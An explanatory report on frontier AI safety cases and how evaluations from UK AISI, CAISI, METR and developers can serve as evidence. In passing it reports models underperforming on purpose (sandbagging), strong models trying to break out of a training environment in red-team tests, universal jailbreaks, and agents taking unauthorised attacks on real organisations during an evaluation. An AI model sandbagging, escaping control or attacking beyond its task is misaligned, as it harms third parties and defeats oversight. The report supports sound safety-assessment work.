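# Government and company capability evaluations as evidence in AI safety cases

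## What is a safety case, and where do evaluations enter it?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades, usually for a regulator who checks them for flaws before operations begin. Since 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have been trying to adapt the practice to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Much of the evidence available for such a case comes from evaluations, which test what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work.

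The usual definition of a safety case comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which describes a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use and environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope covers the system and the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who has access to the model and what monitoring runs alongside it. The objectives define what "safe enough" means. In the paper's example, risk becomes unacceptable at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The arguments must connect the evidence to the objectives, and the reader should presume that the system is unsafe until they do.

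An objective also has to be an outcome. Buhl and colleagues don't count "We tested the model with the best available methods" as a safety claim because it describes a process, so a company could run every known test on a model and still have no safety case.

### Origins in nuclear power, oil, rail and defence

Accidents drove much of the history of safety cases. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces the British requirement to a 1957 fire at the Windscale nuclear site, which led to a licensing law for nuclear installations in 1959 and a revision in 1965. The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 men. Rail regulations were introduced in 1994, as the government broke up and privatised the network, and the Ministry of Defence added safety cases to its procurement standard in 1996. Civil aviation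 uses them unevenly. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, treats a safety case as a route to approval for a new service. Aircraft certification does not require one, yet flying has an extremely low accident rate.

Under a safety-case regime, the regulator sets a goal and the operator has to show that it has met it, whereas older regulation prescribed what to install or inspect. In *Safety Cases*, Wilkinson (2002), then a manager in Australia's offshore safety administration, writes that the main benefit comes from preparing the case. While drafting a case for a 1970s platform, one operator noticed that long stretches of pressure-relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million fixing the problem.

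A safety case can also be close to worthless. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who had led the review into the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, listed among the background causes a history of fuel leaks that raised no concern and a safety case, outsourced in 2004–5, that "produced a large amount of paper". More generally, Sujan and colleagues found no empirical proof that regulation with safety cases works better than regulation without them. Industries adopted them because writing the reasoning down seemed plainly better than keeping it in someone's head. That is a sensible motive, but an AI developer who adopts the format cannot cite a proven safety record for it.

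AI also fits the safety case format awkwardly. Engineers build a reactor to a specification and can say in advance what each part should do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers discover a large model's capabilities after training. AI safety cases therefore have to rely on tests for evidence that design records provide in other fields.

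Some safety engineers think AI safety cases rely far too much on evaluations. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that these cases mostly amount to a claim that nobody found a problem at release. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only one step in the argument. They want a safety case to cover choices such as altering the training process to limit a model's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons. The criticism seems right about what is missing, but tests are still necessary because a developer who filtered the training data would have to check whether the filtering had worked.

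Developers have taken up safety cases in stages. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) noted in 2024 that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each included a form of safety case in their plans for more capable models. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and wants structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues.

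### Claims, arguments, evidence

Most of the AI work discussed here uses a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something a reviewer can inspect, such as a test report. An argument is the rule that justifies inferring a larger claim from evidence or from smaller claims. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which provides a detailed template for cyber risk, relies mainly on two such rules. Decomposition splits a broad claim into parts, and substitution replaces an untestable claim with a similar testable one.

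In their example of substitution, a developer wants to claim that its model performs poorly at finding vulnerabilities, the software flaws that attackers exploit. Nobody can check that against all software, so the developer substitutes a claim that a test report can establish, that the model fails a particular set of vulnerability-finding tasks. The substitution is valid only if the tasks and test conditions represent real vulnerability-finding. CAE diagrams attach this assumption to the argument as a side-claim, which needs its own support, such as expert judgement or an experiment that measures how human practitioners do on the same tasks. If the tasks are unrepresentative, the original claim can be false even when the report is accurate. Decomposition also has a side-claim, that the list of parts is complete.

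A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it. In the vulnerability example it could take several forms:

- An outside researcher uses the model to find a serious flaw in a widely used product. The claim itself is then in doubt (a rebutting defeater).
- The logs show that the testing software crashed during half the tasks, so the evidence is unreliable (an undermining defeater).
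- The tasks come from old student competitions and look nothing like modern software. The scores are correct, but they no longer bear on the claim (an undercutting defeater).

Whoever writes a safety case records such doubts and tries to answer them with more evidence, a narrower claim or a change to the system. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends that people outside the company do some of the searching for doubts, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

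Barrett and colleagues also worked out how quickly small doubts add up. They took a fragment of the cyber template whose conclusion holds only if all seven of its components hold. If each component holds independently with probability *p*, the whole fragment holds with probability *p*⁷, which reaches 95% only when *p* is about 99.3%. Adding the doubts gives the same answer, since seven doubts of 0.7% come to roughly 5%. It is hard to imagine anyone being 99.3% sure that a set of tasks represents real hacking. Barrett and colleagues caution that the figure depends on this chain-like structure, and that supporting one claim with several different lines of argument might lower the confidence required. However, a full safety case has many more than seven components.

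### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds, illustrated by reasons to believe that a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber might be an infant (inability), be in jail (control), or be someone who does not steal (trustworthiness), or the head of the security service might give her word that the diamond is secure (deference).

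**Inability** means that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. To argue this, a red team first takes the attacker's role and lists the ways someone could use the model to do great harm. For each of these, the team designs proxy tasks, which are harmless, testable tasks chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real plan. For example, a proxy for help with a bioweapon could be scoring above 50% on a set of questions about bioweapon development. The developer then trains the model further on the proxy tasks, typically with human demonstrations, and shows that it still fails.

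Capability evaluations are the main evidence here, but the argument also depends on other claims. Clymer and colleagues outline six premises: the red team has found the relevant strategies; the proxy tasks track those strategies; the model fails the tasks; the extra training draws out what the model can do; the model will stay incapable for as long as it is in use; and the red team is about as good at devising attacks as the people it stands in for. Only the third premise is a test result. A developer can make up for some weakness in the others with a margin of safety, by showing that the model fails even much easier versions of the tasks.

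**Control** has nearly the same structure but adds restrictions on the model. The developer assumes that some users, or the model itself, will try their best to cause harm, and argues that they cannot get past the monitoring, filters or isolation. The relevant capability test is whether the model and its users can get past those specific barriers. The argument also needs premises that no capability test can establish, above all that nobody can steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and run it without the barriers.

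In a **trustworthiness** argument, the developer claims that the model would not cause harm even if it could. This requires evidence of how the model behaves across many circumstances, and some reason to expect the same behaviour after release. Capability results can offer limited support. For example, a developer might argue that a model lacks the skills to fake good behaviour until it has a chance to do damage.

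**Deference** relies on the judgement of credible AI advisers. This argument also requires a capability test, because the advisers must judge safety at least as reliably as human decision-makers do, but here a low score counts against the safety case.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through these arguments roughly in this order as models improve. They rate dangerous-capability evaluations as practical and potentially strong evidence, but evidence that scales badly to more capable models. A model able to automate half of the cognitive work in a major economy would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities as well, so inability arguments stop working at about the point where models become very useful.

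*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) illustrates the change in weight with a worked safety case. It started from an earlier Google DeepMind case that relied on inability arguments, and it inherited that case's defeaters. One was that two of the inability claims relied on the same proxy-test method, and neither was supported by an independent evaluation. Many such doubts would have defeated an inability argument on its own. They mattered less in the new case because control measures and other safeguards supported most of the conclusion, and there was even a strong argument for deleting the inability branch.

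### Tests of capability, propensity and safeguards

The different arguments call for different kinds of tests, and published results do not always make clear which kind they come from. In the vulnerability example, a capability evaluation measures how many flaws the model can find when testers give it good tools and do what they can to stop it from refusing. A propensity evaluation measures whether the model tends to probe systems that nobody asked it to touch while doing an ordinary programming job. A safeguard evaluation measures whether a determined user can get past the refusals, filters and account checks that restrict access to the model's capabilities.

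When a model declines to write an exploit, testers learn something about its safeguards but very little about its ability. If they score the refusal as a failure, the model looks weaker than it is. Refusals are also limited as evidence about safeguards. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports Anthropic's warning that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real use. A model might answer the first question properly but comply after the user has reframed the request several times.

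Safeguard tests can also draw on a model's full ability. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its training environment and reach the live internet. A failed attempt is evidence for a control argument about that environment, but it would be poor evidence for an inability argument, since the same models might do a great deal of harm somewhere less secure.

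In 2024 the distinction mattered less in practice. Goemans and colleagues observed that developers then relied largely on inability arguments, whether or not they spelled them out. UK AISI said in its August 2024 statement on safety cases that existing models lacked the capabilities needed for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so arguments from capability evaluations were enough. It expected more capable models to need other kinds of argument and evidence. Some models have since reached the thresholds at which their own developers treat a capability as dangerous.

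Even where inability is still a plausible argument, it rests on problems that UK AISI's researchers describe as unsolved. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to produce a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. The open problems they list include how far to rely on capability evaluations, whether testers are drawing out everything models can do, and whether future models might underperform on purpose. Governments and companies already have many test results, but they produced most of them for purposes other than safety cases. What must someone add to one of those results before it supports a claim that a model is safe?

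## Which evaluation results exist, and what were they made for?

By late 2026, governments and AI companies had a large stock of test results. UK AISI had tested more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025, and its American counterpart had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Testers wanted to inform governments, help developers fix weaknesses, decide what protections a new model needed, or find out how far Chinese models trail American ones. Hardly any had a safety case in mind. Their purposes affected which models they chose, how hard they tested them and how much they published.

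### UK AISI's testing programme

UK AISI began testing in November 2023. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which it published in October 2024, gives several reasons for the work, including checking companies' claims about their models, helping them improve safeguards and preparing the government for new risks. The reasons do not include certifying models, and the institute wrote that "the science is too nascent for independent evaluations to act as a 'certification' function", meaning a confident assurance that a system is safe.

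Deadlines affect many of the results. UK AISI often has to finish before a model's release, so in 2024 it piloted three tiers of testing. Automated tests come first and take a few days to run, or a week or two with checks and reporting. If they show a worrying jump in capability, specialists spend another week or two trying by hand to get the model to perform better. Full expert red-teaming and studies with human participants come last and can take several weeks.

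Under this system, only a worrying result triggers heavier testing, so a reassuring result may come from the lightest tests alone. UK AISI described the automated tier as low in accuracy and warned against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone. It also didn't know how often they miss something that the slower tests would find. Inability arguments depend on low scores, so anyone citing a low score should find out which tier it came from.

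Some of UK AISI's results concern named models. It tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 with the US AI Safety Institute before deployment in late 2024. In spring 2026 it published cyber evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of its simulated network attacks from start to finish. In September it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software or services that the victim relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This result is about the model's propensity to attack rather than its ability, so it bears on a different claim in a safety case than the GPT-5.5 result does.

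UK AISI has also collected propensity evidence by accident. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident and later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

Until December 2025, UK AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, as it explains in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It then brought two years of testing together in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. The main findings were:

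- In cyber security, the best models completed apprentice-level tasks half the time, up from less than 9% in late 2023. In 2025 a model completed expert-level tasks for the first time, meaning tasks that typically require more than ten years of human experience.
- Every frontier model in the institute's latest tests beat human experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. The experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher, which works out at a little over 80%.
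- Non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet.
- Success on software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025.
- On 11 simplified tasks related to self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto other computers, the best success rate rose from under 5% to over 60%.
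- Testers found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system they tried. One system took an expert ten minutes to break. Another, released six months later, took more than seven hours.

The institute also studied persuasion, emotional reliance on chatbots and the use of AI agents in finance. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the government published the findings to improve public understanding. It uses them in policymaking and in its daily work with companies and national security partners.

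UK AISI names no model or company in its charts. Its aim was to illustrate general progress, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers". That is sensible for a public briefing, but a safety case concerns a particular system, and readers can't tell which results in the charts belong to it. The findings are more useful as a source of defeaters. If every frontier model in the latest tests beats experts at troubleshooting, a developer that claims its own frontier model can't do so needs to explain why its model is different.

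The institute describes its test conditions fairly fully, although it withholds details of the high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. It usually ran each task ten times, accessing the models remotely through the developers' systems. Some were pre-release versions or had different safeguards from the public version. It often could not train the models further, didn't give them the maximum computing budget and didn't always build custom tools for them. UK AISI therefore thinks it may be underestimating what models can do. In one experiment, two weeks of work on the tools and prompts around a single model raised its cyber score by nearly ten percentage points. Such underestimates weaken arguments that a model lacks a capability, though not arguments that it has one.

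The institute also cautions that models that succeed in controlled tasks may not succeed in the real world, where cost, delays and integration make the work harder. Its self-replication tasks, for instance, are simplified versions of the real actions, so a model that passes them might still fail at the real ones.

A few of the results do suggest that models lacked certain capabilities. Models struggled to design a plasmid (a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering) from start to finish, and they had low success rates on two of the first three stages of a simulated network attack. These results may soon be out of date. By spring 2026 two models had completed one of UK AISI's attack simulations, and the institute reported that progress on its cyber tasks had been faster than its earlier trends.

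### CAISI and the comparison with Chinese models

The US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, has changed its name twice. It first became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name on the evaluations discussed here. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* confirms that by October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

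In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* lists the aims as sharing information, encouraging voluntary product improvements, and giving the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition. Developers often give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

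Testing without safeguards suits an inability argument, but a reviewer would also need to see CAISI's methods and results. NIST reports that CAISI has completed 40 or more evaluations, including some of unreleased models, but does not name those models.

CAISI's public evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, had a different purpose. CAISI (2026) ran the model on nine benchmarks in cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. In DeepSeek's own tests, it had performed about as well as models only two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. Two of them were not public, so DeepSeek could not easily have trained its model on their answers.

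To combine the scores, CAISI borrowed a method from the statistics of school exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability of success is

*p*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ))).

The odds of success are then e^(θᵢ − δⱼ), so the gap in ability between two models determines the ratio of their odds, which is the same on every task. CAISI rescaled ability so that each additional 200 points triples the odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a 460-point gap that makes GPT-5.5's odds about 12 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed roughly 93% of the time.

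These numbers are good for ranking models, but they would be a poor basis for a claim about cyber attacks. The total gives each of the five domains equal weight, so mathematics, where GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly tie, counts as much as cyber security, where GPT-5.5 solved 71% of the tasks and DeepSeek 32%. A reviewer concerned with hacking would look at the cyber score alone, but CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a subset of the tasks. CAISI also did not set a score at which a model would count as dangerous.

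CAISI reports its test conditions in detail. It ran the model on rented hardware with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to rule out a configuration error. It capped the computing budget for each agent task. CAISI notes that its scores on one popular software benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of differences in prompts, tools and budgets.

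The choice of tasks also affects the size of the gap. UK AISI compared the cyber skills of DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, with those of earlier closed models and estimated that the two were only four to seven months behind. It used a mixture of narrow cyber tasks and simulated networks, while CAISI averaged over five subjects, so both estimates might be right. Either estimate could help a developer argue that releasing a similar model would add little to what attackers already have, but neither shows that the existing models are safe.

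In July 2026, shortly before the planned release of the weights of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the two institutes tested it and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The leading American models achieved full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks and Kimi K3 in none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Yet the testers judged it "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directs it to and gives it initial access to the network. That conclusion is closer to what a safety case needs than a ranking, because it specifies a target and the help the attacker needs. It is also a reason to reject any blanket claim that Kimi K3 can't carry out cyberattacks. However, the simulated network had no active defence, so the result doesn't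 establish what the model could do against an actively defended company network.

Some CAISI results don't concern safety. CAISI measured how often answers from Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, matched Chinese Communist Party talking points. The rate was about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English.

Fewer American results have appeared since then. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, describes a centre with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. Congress had begun asking in August why reports on particular models no longer appeared. The centre still produces guidance. Later in November, it asked for public comment on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

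### Joint exercises by the international network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the network of AI safety institutes, works mainly on testing methods. A joint exercise in July 2025 tested AI agents in the areas of sensitive information leaks, fraud and cyber security. According to UK AISI, the aim was to advance the methods for such tests. The network discussed points of consensus and open questions in February 2026, and met in Seoul that July to continue outlining best practice.

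In a safety case, this work could support a side-claim. For example, a developer might cite the network's agreed practice to defend how it ran a test. The developer would still need a result for its own model.

### Developers' tests under their safety frameworks

Developers test their own models to decide what protections they need. The larger companies have published safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds and commit the company to certain steps when a model reaches them. Companies report the tests in a system card, the document that accompanies a model's release. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine contained capability thresholds and nine had provisions on when to test, but only seven included an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities.

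Anthropic's biological tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, produced a typical mix of evidence. According to METR, Anthropic ran trials to see how much the model helped novices, tested whether it could automate work involved in acquiring a pathogen, and measured its accuracy on LAB-Bench, an open-source set of biology research questions. The relevant threshold in Anthropic's policy, as of December 2025, required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create or obtain biological weapons and deploy them.

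The novice trials come closest to that threshold because they measure help given to the people the policy is meant to guard against. Acquiring a pathogen is only one step towards a weapon, and many harmless users need the skills that LAB-Bench tests. The company has to make one decision from these different results.

OpenAI described deep research, its tool for automated online research, as "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". This described the model before OpenAI added safeguards. The wording closely matches the company's "High" threshold for biology, so OpenAI apparently placed the model just below it. Under the framework that METR quotes, OpenAI can't deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A result just below the threshold may determine which rules apply, but it would make a fragile inability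 argument because it leaves almost no margin for error in the tests.

Companies also define "below the threshold" differently. OpenAI compares the help a novice gets from the model with the help they could get from tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind considers the additional harm that actors with low to medium resources could cause, compared with a world without generative AI. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold and remain under another's. The companies' methods differ too. xAI and Magic, a company that builds coding models, strongly emphasize numerical benchmarks, while Microsoft uses qualitative descriptions to sort models into risk levels.

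A framework may also start from the opposite presumption to a safety case. Amazon's, for example, commits the company to apply safeguards when evaluations demonstrate that a model has crossed a threshold. If the tests are inconclusive, that commitment doesn't require safeguards. In a safety case, an inconclusive test would leave the claim of safety unsupported. So a developer can't simply restate "we found no evidence that the model crossed the threshold" as "the model is below the threshold".

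### METR and other independent evaluators

METR also runs its own tests. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a 50% success rate, measured by how long a human expert would take. According to UK AISI, the tasks cover software, machine learning, cyber security and reasoning, and METR has tested both open and closed models. UK AISI used METR's method to track progress on its own cyber tasks.

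A time horizon could help support a claim that a model can't yet carry out long projects on its own. But it doesn't describe a route to harm, so the developer would first have to show that the harm in question requires a long project. Independent measures can also disagree. UK AISI used METR's time horizons to estimate that open models lag eight months behind closed ones, while an index of mainstream benchmarks from the analysis firm Artificial Analysis gave a lag of four months. UK AISI suspects the estimates differ because some developers optimise more heavily for well-known benchmarks, or because open models have more trouble with long tasks.

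Other organisations contribute in narrower ways. RAND, an American research institute, has assessed biological risk from AI, and the ARC Prize Foundation supplied one of the non-public reasoning tests that CAISI used. The security company Gray Swan AI worked with UK AISI on a public competition to attack AI agents. They found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit). A developer therefore can't offer a high capability score as evidence that its safeguards work.

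Outsiders generally depend on the developer for access to a model before its release. UK AISI calls its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary, and CAISI works under negotiated agreements. METR found that all twelve frameworks it reviewed contain accountability measures, which can include third parties helping with evaluations.

### Possible uses in a safety case

| Producer | Purpose | Model version tested | Safeguards | What is published | Claim it could serve |
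|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, trends report | Inform government and the public about progress | More than 30 systems, unnamed | Sometimes different from the public version | Combined results, without details of high-risk tasks | Doubts about a developer's inability claim |
| UK AISI, named models | Assess particular models, some before release | For example o1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Depends on the test | Findings on each model | Ability or propensity of that model |
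| CAISI, testing agreements | Inform government and encourage product improvements | Developers' models, some unreleased | Often reduced or removed | Number of evaluations, without model names | Inability, if the reviewer can see the results |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Compare Chinese and American models | Downloadable weights at the maximum reasoning setting | As released | Scores, settings and computing budgets | Ability relative to other models |
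| International network | Agree on testing methods | Agents, to try out methods | Not the focus | Lessons and open questions | A side-claim that a test method is sound |
| Developers | Decide what protections a model needs | Their own new models | Off in some tests, such as those of deep research | System cards | The model is below a stated threshold |
| METR, time horizons | Track the length of tasks that models can complete | Open and closed models | Not the focus | Time-horizon estimates | Limits on what a model can do alone |

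To connect its tests more closely to decisions about risk, UK AISI set a goal in 2024 of linking a set of evaluations to each capability threshold and defining in advance which results would count as crossing it. Where nobody has done this, someone has to decide what a score means after the test, usually when they already know the score.

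## How does a published result become evidence for a safety claim?

A test score supports a safety claim only through a chain of further claims about attackers, targets, tasks and test conditions. The best-developed public example of such a chain is the cyber inability template by Goemans and colleagues, a joint project of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and UK AISI. The template concerns a hypothetical model and contains no test results, so a developer would have to supply its own. From top to bottom, the main line of the argument is:

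1. Deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. The model gives attackers no dangerous help with conventional cyberattacks, even without safeguards.
3. In particular, it cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure.
4. It performs below a set threshold on tasks that stand in for that skill.
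5. It scored below the threshold in a particular test, and the testers drew out what it could do.

A test report can establish the score in the last line. Everything else needs support from somewhere else.

### From cyber risk to one attacker and one target

Goemans and colleagues don't define "unacceptable" risk with a number because they think nobody can yet evaluate a numerical risk threshold for frontier AI reliably. They also think that tying test scores to one would suggest a rigour that doesn't exist. Someone outside the safety case has to decide how much risk is acceptable, taking the model's benefits into account. A full safety case would cover weapons of mass destruction and loss of control as well as cyber, and would have to show that its list of risks is complete and that several acceptable risks don't add up to an unacceptable one.

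The template divides cyber risk into conventional attacks, which rely on well-understood techniques already in use, and novel attacks, which would use methods nobody has seen yet. The two categories cover every possible attack because "novel" means "not conventional".

Capability tests contribute almost nothing to the argument about novel attacks, since nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has thought of. The evidence for that argument is that the developer monitors how people use the model and what attackers are doing generally, has a procedure for revising the safety case when something new turns up, and has an emergency plan for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues record two defeaters that a developer would have to answer even with perfect test results. Harm might occur before the monitoring detects it, especially if people can download the model and run it themselves,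 and a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw its own product.

For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models. Each combines a threat actor, a method and a target. The template has seven tiers of threat actor, from a novice with no technical skills up to a well-resourced nation state. Its worked example uses two neighbouring tiers:

- A **technical non-expert** has some technical background but little or no knowledge of cyber security, like a data analyst or an engineer.
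- A **cybersecurity apprentice** has one to three years of professional experience, or is a less-skilled hacker for hire or an opportunistic criminal.

Both have up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend, so they differ only in skill. The target is critical national infrastructure, such as energy, water, transport, health or telecommunications systems. Uplift means the model lets the non-expert operate as effectively as someone in the apprentice tier or higher.

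Developers can't test every combination of actor, method and target. Goemans and colleagues suggest testing at least the easiest ones, reasoning that a model that can't help with a basic attack is unlikely to help with an advanced one. This assumes that the same tasks are difficult for models and people. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a reason to doubt that, since AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly but easily completes others that people find hard. A model might therefore fail in the basic scenario and still be useful to a skilled attacker, which seems worth adding to the template as a defeater.

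The definition of uplift also leaves out the volume of attacks. A model that let an apprentice launch a hundred times as many attacks, all at apprentice level, would not count as providing uplift. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call for a framework that covers both volume and sophistication.

A developer can justify its choice of risk models by citing threat research from recognised authorities or by asking outsiders to check its analysis. The main defeater is that governments keep some attack methods classified, so a developer could overlook a route to harm that national security agencies know well. Working with those agencies would make this less likely.

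### From the attacker to a test with a threshold

Nobody can responsibly test a model by having a novice use it to attack a real power station, so the template uses two sets of proxy tasks, one for discovering vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. Both consist of capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), exercises in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. CTFs are easy to score, because the player either finds the string or doesn't, and they come in many levels of difficulty. The discovery tasks would range from locating a known flaw with the help of a short description to finding complex flaws that existing security tools miss.

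Each set of tasks has a threshold that corresponds to a tier of attacker. To set the threshold, evaluators need to know how people in each tier perform on the same tasks using only internet search. Suppose non-experts solve 10% of the tasks and apprentices solve 40%. If non-experts solve 40% when they use the model, the model has raised them to apprentice level.

The wording of the threshold matters. In one place, Goemans and colleagues give an example claim that the model did not score *higher than* the apprentice baseline. Elsewhere they say the results should show that the model can't enable someone to perform *as well as* a higher-tier attacker. A model that exactly matches the apprentices would satisfy the first wording but fail the second. Barrett and colleagues include this kind of inconsistency in their checklist of common flaws. Their example is an argument that uses "uplift" in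 a stricter sense at the top than further down.

The developer then has to argue that the tasks and thresholds are adequate. The tasks can either resemble the steps of the real attack or predict success at it in some other way. Whether existing cyber tests are realistic enough to do either is a large, separate question. The developer could cite human experiments, expert judgement, and studies of how well people can predict a model's results under untested conditions.

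Experiments are the better evidence, but study participants may not share real attackers' motives or practical constraints. Goemans and colleagues concede that the lack of reliable data on human uplift makes an inability case less credible.

There are two defeaters at this step:

- Evaluators who work under commercial pressure have an incentive to choose tasks that the model does badly on.
- Combined scores may not reflect how skills interact. A model with modest scores for discovery and exploitation might be more dangerous than either score suggests.

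Goemans and colleagues propose outside validation of the tasks as a partial answer. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a team correct for its own bias by replacing any task it notices is particularly difficult with an easier one. If the model fails the easier task, that is more convincing evidence that it lacks the capability.

### From the threshold to a result

Testers can run the same tasks in several ways. In a fully automated test, the model works alone. In an automated test with human oversight, a person can give hints or adjust the tools, and the testers look for the least help the model needs to succeed. In a human uplift experiment, participants try to complete the tasks with the model's assistance. A developer may need more than one of these because attackers can use a model in different ways, such as asking it for advice or building an agent that carries out the attack without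 them. Expert input supports the choice of test setups.

The claim below the setup is the result, for example that the model scored 12% on the discovery tasks when working alone. This is the only place in the template where a published score fits directly. The developer supports the claim with the test report and either an independent review or a second analysis to catch errors in how the team ran or interpreted the test.

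A safety case also needs to claim that the testers elicited enough of the model's ability. The effort they need depends on the attacker, since a data analyst with $1,000 will probably improve the model less than a nation state would. Evidence for the claim includes a documented process, transcripts reviewed by outsiders, and further training on example solutions. The claim could be defeated if other people keep better techniques secret, if a nation state has better training data, or if a model whose abilities suddenly jump sandbags despite the extra training. A conservative threshold leaves room for some of these errors. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought existing models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, but a developer today could not simply cite that judgement.

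The template has eight defeaters, and Goemans and colleagues suggest mitigations without working them out. Barrett and colleagues apply Assurance 2.0, a stricter method developed by the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby, in which an open defeater leaves a claim and every claim above it unsupported. By that standard, the template's top claim would be unsupported until the developer dealt with each defeater by refuting it, changing the system or the argument, or explicitly accepting the remaining risk.

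### "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network

UK AISI has published cyber results that seem to fit this argument. The best known come from "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network. UK AISI built it because CTFs, even expert-level ones, test skills in isolation, while real attackers must chain dozens of steps across many machines. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) describes it as a 32-step attack, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which the institute estimates would take people 20 hours.

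The model starts with access to the network and an instruction to attack it. Testers count how many of the 32 steps it completes. Each attempt ends after at most 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the testers told the model whether it had completed the task but gave it no signals of partial progress. UK AISI says it normally switches off developers' cyber classifiers (filters that detect hacking activity) for its cyber tests, as an inability argument requires.

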